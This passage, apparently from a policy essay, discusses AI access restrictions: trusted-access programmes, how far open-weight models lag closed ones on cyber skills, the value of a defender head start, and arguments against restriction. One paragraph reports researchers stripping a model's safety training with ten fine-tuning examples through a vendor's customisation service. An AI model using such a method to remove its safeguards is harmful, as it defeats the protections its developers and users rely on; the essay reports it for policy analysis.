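A gatekeeper faces less pressure to break a rule if most legitimate customers can get access within it, as cancer patients could through the thalidomide registry. Suppose customers would pay $100 million a year for an excluded use, and $90 million of that would come from people with a good reason for it. If those people can buy it through a trusted-access programme, breaking the rule is worth at most $10 million a year, and a much smaller penalty is enough to deter it.

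Banning AI tools doesn't by itself end demand for them. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Gomes expects monitored services with subsidised access to make more of this use auditable, though not use by people deliberately avoiding oversight.

Verified access works best when the legitimate customers are few and easy to identify, such as virologists or companies that test computer security. It can't make a restriction to low-stakes uses last, because almost everyone who wants help with a contract or a blood test has a good reason, and admitting them all would effectively lift the restriction. A seller that earns money from each approval shouldn't check applicants itself. An outside body could check them for a fee that is the same whether it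 accepts or rejects them.

### How much time open-weight models leave

All these measures work better on models that companies keep on their own computers than on models anyone can download, known as open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI had estimated a longer gap for cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

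If the cybersecurity gap also applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April, an open-weight model would match it by October or November. These estimates are averages over many tests, so an open model may catch up sooner on some dangerous skills than on others. A company can restrict each new model, so that the public, including attackers, stays about half a year behind. That delay lasts only as long as the company improves its models fast enough to stay ahead.

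A six-month delay can help defenders a lot. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious software flaws, and defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. About 350 are left after three months, and about 105 after six and a half months. The real benefit is probably smaller, since many users never install the fixes, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Defenders also gain nothing from the delay unless they have access to the restricted model during it. A head start is less useful against biological weapons, because developing and widely distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than six months.

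It is already too late for a law that confines only closed models to low-stakes uses such as entertainment. Open-weight models can already draft leases and explain blood tests, so law firms could switch to them immediately. A law could instead bind the businesses that use AI. Under the EU's high-risk rules, once they apply, a bank that assesses borrowers with AI will have duties whether it rents a closed model or downloads an open one. Inspectors can find banks and hospitals far more easily than they can find copies of a file, so this kind of rule doesn't depend on how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

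### The case against restricting access

Gomes argues that restricting access can make AI less safe. Most countries can't train their own advanced models. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%, and only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the necessary chips. A hospital in one of the other countries can download an open-weight model and adapt it. Without that option, the hospital may have to send patient data to a foreign company, or its staff may use a forbidden service that nobody monitors.

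Openness also helps safety research. O'Brien and colleagues had to retrain their filtered models on hundreds of millions of tokens to test whether dangerous knowledge stayed out. Outside researchers can't freely do this to a model kept only on its maker's computers, so the maker largely decides who may look for the model's faults.

Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own service for customising models, so closed models are vulnerable too. But OpenAI can change or withdraw that service, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Gomes also cites the smuggling of AI chips as evidence that restrictions push activity out of sight. Some buyers do evade the chip controls, but that doesn't show how many others the controls stop.

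A government could protect research by giving independent scientists supervised access to the weights and letting them publish their findings without the company's permission. A domain restriction can regulate diagnosis without restricting other uses of the same model, so a hospital could still be allowed to download it.

The objection about concentrated power is harder to answer. If a law limited the public to games and stories while the developer kept using the same model to design products and plan its lobbying, the developer would keep an advantage that everyone else had to give up. To prevent this, the restriction has to cover the developer's own use too. Sanders and Casar's bill forbids internal deployment of the systems it bans, but internal use is the hardest for outsiders to see.
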